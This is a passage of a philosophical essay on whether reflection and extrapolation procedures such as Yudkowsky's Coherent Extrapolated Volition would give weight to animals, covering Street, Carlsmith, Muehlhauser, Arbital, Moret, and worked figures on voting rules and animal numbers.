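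Moral *realists* hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are. The realist Derek Parfit hoped that people who knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would nearly all come to similar moral beliefs. A realist doesn't have to expect such agreement, because some people might never be able to recognise the truth. But if thoughtful people never agreed, it would be harder to believe that they were all perceiving the same moral truths.

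Smith expected agreement for a different reason. He pointed out that people change their minds when they argue about morality, and that past disputes, such as those over slavery, eventually ended in wide agreement. He thought the remaining disputes often persist because people refuse to reflect, for example by deferring to a religious authority without question.

A third group looks for commitments that nobody can avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists hold that moral obligations come from our nature as rational agents and bind all rational beings, whatever they want. Kant thought these obligations were owed only to humans, but Christine Korsgaard, who works in this tradition, extends them to animals in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). When you go to the dentist, she argues, you treat ending your toothache as worth pursuing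 simply because you are a creature for whom things can go well or badly. Things can also go well or badly for a hen, so by the same reasoning her good is worth pursuing too.

David could reply that he wants his toothache cured because it is *his*, and that he never claimed it mattered objectively. Korsgaard can point out that he also expects the dentist to see his pain as a reason to help. But he might expect this only from other humans, as a member of a club expects help from other members. Her argument works only on people who think their suffering is bad in a way anyone should recognise, which is probably most people.

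Street thinks no argument could. Her main example, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary emperor who values torturing people for fun above everything else. He has all the facts, reasons perfectly, and has no other value that conflicts with the torture. Street thinks he has every reason to keep torturing people.

Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject Street's view. She replies that a perfectly coherent Caligula would be unlike any tyrant who has ever lived. Real people who enjoy cruelty also want to be loved, or to think well of themselves, and these other values give them reasons to stop. Once we imagine a being with none of these other values, he seems more like an alien, and it is less shocking that his reasons differ from ours. She adds that his reasons don't change ours, and that we would still have excellent reasons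 to lock him up.

### Indifference is easier than cruelty

Street's first reply is less reassuring about animals, because being indifferent to hens doesn't take a psychology as extraordinary as Caligula's. A person only has to lack a concern that other people have. Aristotle thought that animals exist for our sake, Kant denied that we owe them anything, and Peter Carruthers defended a similar view in 1992. None of them had a psychology like Caligula's, and most of their other values were ordinary.

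However, someone who is consistently indifferent to animal suffering has to accept things that most people won't, such as that scalding hens alive on an automated farm is no worse than scalding potatoes. Nobody has measured how many people would accept this, but it is probably a small minority, judging by animal cruelty laws and by how differently people rate killing a pig and destroying a chair.

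Complete indifference to animals is uncommon today, though not bizarre. Indifference to some animals is normal. Hardly anyone worries about rats in the cellar or fish in a net, including people who love their dogs. Someone who loves a dog already cares about one animal, so we can appeal to consistency in arguing that he should care about others, which we can't do with Caligula because he has no such concern.

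Smith could say that Aristotle would have changed his mind if he had reflected better. Aristotle also defended slavery, in a society that depended on it. That seems a fair point about Aristotle. But if we assume that anyone who disagrees with us hasn't reflected enough, then no amount of disagreement could count against Smith's view.

To say what *humans* value, we don't need to settle whether Caligula or an alien would come to agree with us. Humans start with much in common, including sympathy that is easily aroused by an animal in pain, and Street could accept that people who start with similar values will end up with similar values. It is therefore reasonable to expect nearly everyone to agree, after careful reflection, that animal suffering counts for something. There is much less reason to expect agreement on how much it counts, because people can disagree about that without being ignorant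 or inconsistent.

### Who chooses the corrections?

Clara and David went through the same corrections, but someone had to choose which corrections to make. Carlsmith thinks this is a deep problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value.

Human values are tangled up with habits, moods and beliefs, so we can't isolate them and leave them unchanged while improving the rest of the mind. We could do that with a robot whose goal of making paperclips was stored separately, by giving it unlimited knowledge and checking that its goal had not changed. A procedure for idealising a person's values will therefore partly create those values as well as find them.

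Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Should an altruist's idealised self have read it? The altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it and an awakening afterwards. Similarly, suppose a year of work on a pig farm would stop Clara minding how pigs live, while a year at a sanctuary would make her unable to eat pork. Both years would give her true and vivid experience. If she did both, the order might matter, because the first could change how she saw the second.

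One way to choose a procedure is to require full information, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn. But a being who knew everything would need a brain unlike any human's, and Anna might find its values incomprehensible. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a galaxy-sized brain telling him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead of some arrangement of light and mirrors that he can't understand. Full information also wouldn't settle a conflict between two things Anna values for their own sake.

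We could instead let Anna choose the procedure. But she may be as undecided about this as she is about the eggs, and if her choice can't be wrong, she can't later discover that she chose badly. Or we could use the procedure she would choose after being idealised, but that is circular. It also rules out very little, because people who have been successfully brainwashed tend to approve of the brainwashing.

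Carlsmith partly accepts the vagueness. Different procedures may still give the same result on some things, and he says that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to torture cats. But he also thinks of these imaginary selves as advisers whose advice a person can refuse. If Anna learned that a wiser version of herself would no longer care about hens, she would have a good reason to ask why, but she wouldn't be obliged to stop caring. This seems right, and it limits how much a forecast of anyone's reflective values can settle, because the person could reasonably reject those values even if the forecast were perfectly accurate.

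### One man's attempt

Few people have tried to write down what their own idealised values would be. Luke Muehlhauser tried while deciding, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which beings matter morally. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) treats a moral judgment as a forecast of what he would value if he knew more and had more time to consider the arguments.

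In the most demanding version of his method, he imagines a large population of copies of himself who learn many facts, hear many arguments and then advise him together. He can't check his forecast of their advice, so he also makes forecasts he can check, such as what he will think about a case in two months. He treats his present intuitions as evidence that contains errors, and gives less weight to any he would disown, such as his disgust at spiders. He also asks how he would feel about a practice if he had been born in another century, or into a world where everyone did it. He says he used only a small part of this method for the judgments he published.

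It did change at least one of them. Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb, who pursues goals but feels no satisfaction at achieving them and no disappointment at failing. Carruthers thought Phenumb obviously deserves moral concern. Muehlhauser agreed at first, but on reflection leaned towards thinking that Phenumb's consciousness gives him no moral status if none of his experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. For the same reason, he isn't sure he would care about a fish that was aware of its injuries but not bothered by them.

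His larger change of mind was about facts. He had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line between conscious and non-conscious animals, perhaps based on whether they have a cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. He found none, and became more willing to believe that a wide range of animals are conscious. He put the chance that an animal has a kind of consciousness he would care about at 80% for chickens and cows, 70% for rainbow trout, 25% for fruit flies and 20% for a species of crab. He called these numbers made-up and hard to justify. Even so, Open Philanthropy began to look into grants for fish welfare, partly because he saw no large difference between the case for chickens and the case for trout.

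Muehlhauser's case is good evidence of what reflection can do for someone like Clara. He began by caring about other beings' pain because he knows what his own is like, and extended that concern as far as the evidence seemed to support. Someone who began like David might have read the same research and felt no need to fund work to help fish. Muehlhauser expects only partial agreement, and doubts that a sensible version of the process would lead all his readers to roughly the same values. He also reports that he ended the project more convinced of his main assumptions about consciousness than when he began, and allows that this may just be confirmation bias.

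He postponed the question of moral weight, although he thought it probably mattered more. If he became certain that chickens are conscious in the way he cares about, the expected moral weight he gives a chicken would rise by a quarter. But if he decided to count a conscious chicken's suffering at a tenth of a person's instead of a thousandth, that weight would rise a hundredfold. He could not make that decision from discoveries about chickens' brains alone.

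## Extrapolating the values of humanity as a whole

Clara and David still disagreed about how much a hen matters after going through the same corrections, and extrapolating humanity's values would mean reconciling about eight billion people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) asked what the builders of a very powerful AI should tell it to do, given that they have no right to impose their own morality on everyone else and would probably get some of it wrong. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions and act on that.

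In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but his *volition* is for box B. Likewise, if Anna picks her eggs because the carton misleadingly shows a meadow, her volition is for different eggs.

Nobody knows how to carry out the proposal, and Yudkowsky admitted that parts of the essay were out of date within two days. But the definition is specific enough for us to ask how animals would fare under each clause.

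### Clause by clause

CEV is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.

*Knowing more* would show Anna how the hens live. It helps animals less when people, like David, already know the facts and discount them.

*Thinking faster* also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. This clause could help hens a great deal, because farmers cage them only to produce eggs cheaply. If people found another way to get the same breakfast, even slight concern for hens would be enough to make them prefer it.

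*Being more the people we wish we were* lets our ideals overrule our impulses. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, a man who enjoys tormenting cats and is ashamed of it would stop enjoying it. But the farmer's son who wishes he were less sentimental would care less about pigs. Yudkowsky guessed that most people want to be better than they are, but admitted that he was relying only on intuition. Even if he is right, they may not think that being better involves caring more about animals.

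*Growing up further together* means that the AI should imagine people developing alongside others, since that is how they form their values. Vegans and farmers could argue for as long as they needed, though animals could not take part. The Riverside students' pledges to avoid factory-farmed meat varied greatly between discussion groups, so the people someone talks with can matter a lot, and can push them either way.

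People also get some control over the process. The AI should extrapolate their values *as they wish*, so Ben could ask it to ignore his love of bacon when deciding what happens to pigs. It should also interpret the result *as they wish*, which allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. This may matter most to animals, because the first version needn't be final. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's extrapolated majority could choose whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in the next round.

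### How much agreement it takes

Under the two remaining clauses, the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes *converge* and *cohere*. If the outcome depends on decisions humanity hasn't yet made, the AI should leave the options open.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as on how many people hold it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and *muddled* (self-contradictory) one held by 60%. Someone who wants both to ban slaughterhouses and to keep eating ordinary meat is muddled, so her support for the ban would count for little until the AI worked out which of the two she would give up.

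Yudkowsky also thought that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In his example, our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He says the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This rule looks very favourable to animals. If there is a good chance that wiser people would be horrified by sow crates, that is a reason to stop using them now, even if nobody yet understands why.

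This rule might not help animals, though, because later in the same essay Yudkowsky decided that it might not belong in the starting procedure. He listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among practices that people might one day view as we now view slavery, but the list doesn't read as a forecast, since it also includes sending children to school and buying mass-produced tools.

Yudkowsky gave one reason to expect human wishes to cohere more than they do now. When two nations hate each other, their wishes cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This argument may not favor hens. Almost nobody hates them, but people keep them in cages to get cheap eggs, and wishes for cheap eggs add up just as well as love does.

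He also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent beings and torture them, since the rule would harm none of the voters. Farm animals are already in those beings' position. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen and refused to write a safeguard into the procedure, because that would impose the programmers' own morality. At most he would appoint a *Last Judge*, who could look at the result and switch the AI off.

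Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds a check. The AI would separately extrapolate the people who helped build it, and this extrapolated group would have a single yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity. If the group voted no, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore the welfare of others if it had unchecked power. This filter would protect hens only if "others" includes them. It would then leave out a good deal of humanity, because humans already have almost unchecked power over hens and many ignore their welfare.

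### Whose values go in

In both accounts, the AI extrapolates only the humans now alive. Animals count to the extent that those people would care about them. Arbital gives three reasons for not including other mammals directly:

1. We could be wrong to think that they matter. If we are right, our extrapolated selves will include them anyway.
2. Extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to rule over other animals and make them suffer.
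3. Not everyone cares about animals, and it is fairer for those who do to use their own share of influence on protecting them.

Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify the builders in extrapolating only their own values. The third reason has to explain why all humans get a share and no animals do, and it relies largely on humans' power to support the project, obstruct it or fight over it. An equal share for every living human is a simple rule that people might accept instead of fighting. If vegans insisted on adding animals, other people might insist on adding their ancestors or their gods, and the agreement could collapse.

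But if shares depend on power, equal shares are hard to defend. The people best placed to bargain over such an AI would be heads of governments and companies, who don't usually settle things by giving every human equal weight. Like hens, babies and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI can't obstruct the project. Arbital includes these people partly because leaving them out would be nasty and because they will have to live in the resulting future, and both reasons also apply to hens. It adds that the relatives of powerless people might take offence, and some people would take offence on behalf of hens too.

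Moret makes the opposite case in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). Moret asks us to imagine extrapolating only men's values, or only those of the head of the company that builds the AI. Men who knew more and thought better might well decide to treat women as equals. We would still reject the plan, because they might not, and women would be harmed.

Moret thinks that extrapolating only human values risks neglecting animals, just as extrapolating only men's values would risk neglecting women, and that the risk to animals is greater. People care less about animals than about other people, and they have so far used their power over animals to run factory farms. If men had kept women in cages for decades to get slightly better food, we would trust an extrapolation of men's values even less. Moret proposes including every being with a non-negligible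 chance of being sentient.

### Could slave owners have reasoned their way out?

Moret's argument depends on how far reflection can correct values that start out narrow. People who discuss CEV have debated this using the example of slave owners in the nineteenth-century American South.

Optimists say that slave owners' extrapolated values would have given black and white people roughly equal worth. They argue that otherwise, either the facts would have to justify racism or slave owners' basic norms of reasoning would have to be radically unlike ours. They also point out that society stopped defending slavery fairly quickly, which would be puzzling if no experience or argument could have changed a slave owner's mind.

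Sceptics reply that some slave owners may have valued white people more as an end in itself, and no fact refutes a value of that kind. Extrapolation can remove contradictions from people's values, but it has to start from the values they have. Sceptics can still expect, without being certain, that support for slavery wouldn't have survived extrapolation, because the arguments for it were so poor.

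The sceptics have the stronger case. The optimists assume that anyone who knows the facts and reasons well will agree with us, but Street's example of a coherent Caligula casts doubt on that. The history they cite is also weak evidence, since the American South gave up slavery after losing a war and then enforced segregation for much of the next century.

Even if the optimists are right about slave owners, animals are a harder case. Defenders of slavery relied heavily on false claims about what black people could do, and had trouble explaining Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became one of the best writers and speakers in the country. David makes no false claim about hens, and no hen will challenge his view by writing or speaking as Douglass did.

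### What would an extrapolated squirrel want?

Moret's proposal requires extrapolating an animal's volition. He suggests that the AI build a detailed model of, for example, a squirrel's mind, then give the model more knowledge and time to think without changing the squirrel itself. He admits that nobody knows what the improved model would want. But he argues that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones, and that people can't work out their own extrapolated values without help either.

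Most of Yudkowsky's clauses do not apply to a squirrel, because it has no ideals about what kind of squirrel to be and no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate its values. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with infants. If we improved a six-month-old's mind using only what is already in it, we might get a "super-infant" instead of an adult, because it is parents who think babies should grow up. Similarly, if we improved a squirrel's mind until it understood economics, most of its opinions would come from whoever designed the improvements.

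We can be confident, without extrapolating anything, that the squirrel would rather not suffer. A simpler plan would be to have the AI protect animals' welfare without giving them votes. Someone would then have to decide how much their welfare counts, which is what people disagree about.

Giving animals equal votes would also put humans in a minority. The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit write that people slaughter about 70 billion chickens a year. If all those chickens lived for 47 days, as American ones do, about nine billion would be alive at any moment, more than the number of humans.

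Moret answers several other objections. Wolves want to hunt, but he thinks the wishes of their prey would prevail, because the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. To those who call his plan undemocratic because most people would vote against it, he replies that everyone affected by a decision, including animals, has a claim to representation. A being would get a say only once it existed, because otherwise the AI could meet its goal by creating billions of digital minds with trivial wishes and satisfying them all.

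He is less sure that anyone should try to carry out the plan. It might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off, and a botched version could be worse than a botched CEV. An AI designed to value digital minds, for example, might create huge numbers of them and misjudge whether they were suffering. So he claims only that there are strong reasons to include animals, and accepts that other reasons could outweigh them.

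Today's AI systems do neither. They learn from what people have already written and from ratings of their answers, so they are closer to stated values than to reflective ones. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) says that the guidelines for human raters don't cover compassion for animals. Developers can train models to show it, but the effect may not last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a small language model trained on about 3,000 artificial documents associating AI with concern for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions with compassionate answers, though the documents also contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. *Helpfulness Hurts* found that the kind of later training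 matters. A similar model fell from 60% to 36% after training on general helpful answers, but scored 65% after training on programming, not significantly different from where it started. These are short tests marked by another AI, and the researchers belong to a group that wants AI to be compassionate. Still, if a few thousand examples about something else can change what a system says about animals, its answers are poor evidence of what humanity would conclude on reflection.

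### One divided population, three rules

Suppose that reflection left humanity divided, with 20% of people caring strongly about animals, 60% caring a little and 20% not caring at all. Take 100 such people, and give each of them 100 points of influence to spend on all the issues that matter to them. The question is whether to close the factory farms:

| Group | People | Weight of a pig's suffering against a human's | Points each spends to close the farms | Points each spends to keep them |
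|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care strongly | 20 | 1/10 | 50 | 0 |
| Care a little | 60 | 1/1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Don't care | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

One rule is to *average* the weights. The mean is 0.2 × 1/10 + 0.6 × 1/1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.0206, or about 1/49. The 20 people who care strongly contribute 97% of it. The median is 1/1,000, about a twentieth of the mean. So the choice between mean and median would matter more to pigs than persuading everyone in the bottom group to care a little, which would barely raise the mean and wouldn't change the median.

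Another rule is to let people *bargain*. Arbital borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates to an imaginary parliament can spend much of their limited influence on the issue they care about most. In a simple version, the side that spends more points wins. The animals' side spends 20 × 50 + 60 × 2 = 1,120 and the farms' side 80 × 5 = 400, so the farms close, even though 80 of the 100 people would on balance keep them.

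Arbital predicts something like this, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a very powerful AI provided for them, so a small but determined minority should be able to prevent it. But if the other 80 people each spent 15 points on keeping the farms, they would win by 1,200 to 1,120. The 20 who care strongly have also used half their influence on the farms, leaving less for everything else. Arbital treats this as fair. Moret could reply that animals shouldn't have to depend on sympathetic people giving up half their influence, just as women governed by a men-only parliament shouldn't have to depend on kind men giving up half their votes.

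The outcome of a bargain also depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original model, a delegate chosen at random would become dictator. Arbital now rejects this rule, after Thomas Cederborg pointed out that it gives enormous power to people who want to do harm. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The value of letting the talks fail is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would accept almost any deal. People who care strongly about animals would be especially easy to threaten in this way, because creating a great deal of animal suffering would take few resources.

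The third rule is a *veto* for any group of at least 20%. If the AI needs every such group's permission to keep the farms running, the people who care strongly can close them. If it instead needs permission to close them, the people who don't care can keep them open for cheap bacon. The two groups are the same size and both can use the veto, so the result depends entirely on the default when they disagree.

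### Multiplying weight by number

A low weight can still produce a large total, because there are so many animals. The table multiplies Browning and Veit's figures by two possible weights:

| Slaughtered each year | Counted at 1/100 | Counted at 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion chickens | 700 million | 7 million |
| 1.5 billion pigs | 15 million | 150,000 |
| Total | 715 million | 7.15 million |

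At a weight of 1/100, the animals slaughtered in a year suffer as much as 715 million people would if they went through the same things. Most of these animals live short lives, however. If chickens live for 47 days and pigs for about six months, the total is equivalent to keeping about 98 million people in those conditions all the time, or about one million at the lower weight. That is one person for every 82 people alive, or one for every 8,000 or so at the lower weight. These figures leave out fish and assume that every farm is a bad one.

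An AI that made this calculation would probably condemn factory farming at either weight, but many people would object to the calculation itself. In the American experiment with humans and pigs, most participants said that no number of pigs could justify killing ten humans. Someone who thinks this way about all human interests would consider animals' interests only when choosing between options that are equally good for humans, however many animals were involved. We can't represent this person's view with a weight of zero, since she would free the pigs if humans lost nothing by it. We also can't average her view with Clara's, because her view has no numerical weight to average.

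But those participants were refusing to kill people, whereas closing a farm only makes food more expensive. The AI would need to find out whether their priority for humans extends to small pleasures. If it covers only serious interests, such as life and health, they could condemn cages without multiplying suffering by the number of animals, and still refuse to let the suffering of any number of monkeys outweigh a human life.

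### What could change for animals

Animals have the most to gain from CEV in farming, because people could give up cages without losing anything they care about deeply. But CEV might not end meat production, because most people object more to how farms treat animals than to killing them, and many don't want to switch to substitutes even at the same price. An AI that followed their wishes might give pigs good lives and painless deaths, which Tom Regan's followers would still oppose.

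Experiments on animals are a harder case, since some of them save human lives. People who put humans first for reasons that survive reflection would probably keep the useful experiments until there was a better alternative. A powerful AI might replace them with computer simulations, but Moret warns that a sufficiently detailed simulation of an animal might suffer. If so, simulations could increase the total suffering, because researchers could run a million copies of an experiment they would once have performed on 50 pigs.

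Reflection could lead to its most surprising conclusions about wild animals. Hunger, disease and predators kill huge numbers of them, many soon after birth, and Moret thinks most wild animals' lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If Clara cares about needless suffering whatever its cause, she may decide that someone should help them. People already vaccinate wild foxes against rabies, though mainly to protect themselves and their dogs, and a powerful AI could do far more to reduce wild animals' suffering.

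However, many people want nature left alone. Some want this because they believe wild animals live happily, and learning more would weaken their wish. Others value wildness for its own sake, and could still want lions to exist even if they knew exactly how lions kill zebras. Nothing in the definition of CEV would remove that wish, and several of its rules would protect it. Redesigning an ecosystem is a specific change that an AI would have to bring about, so it would need broad agreement under Yudkowsky's more cautious rule. If the AI found that humanity might decide either way, it would leave the options open, and wild animals would continue to suffer in the meantime.

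Bargaining could produce a compromise, such as treating wild animals' diseases while leaving species and landscapes as they are. That would satisfy people who love forests for their beauty or variety, but not those who value a forest because nobody manages it. The latter might want the same kind of wilderness on other planets. Moret fears that settlers could spread wild animals' suffering far beyond Earth by creating such wilderness, or by accident if microbes on a spacecraft eventually evolved into animals. Under his proposal, the new animals' interests would count as soon as they existed. If the base included only humans, the animals' fate would depend on whether enough people cared about their suffering.
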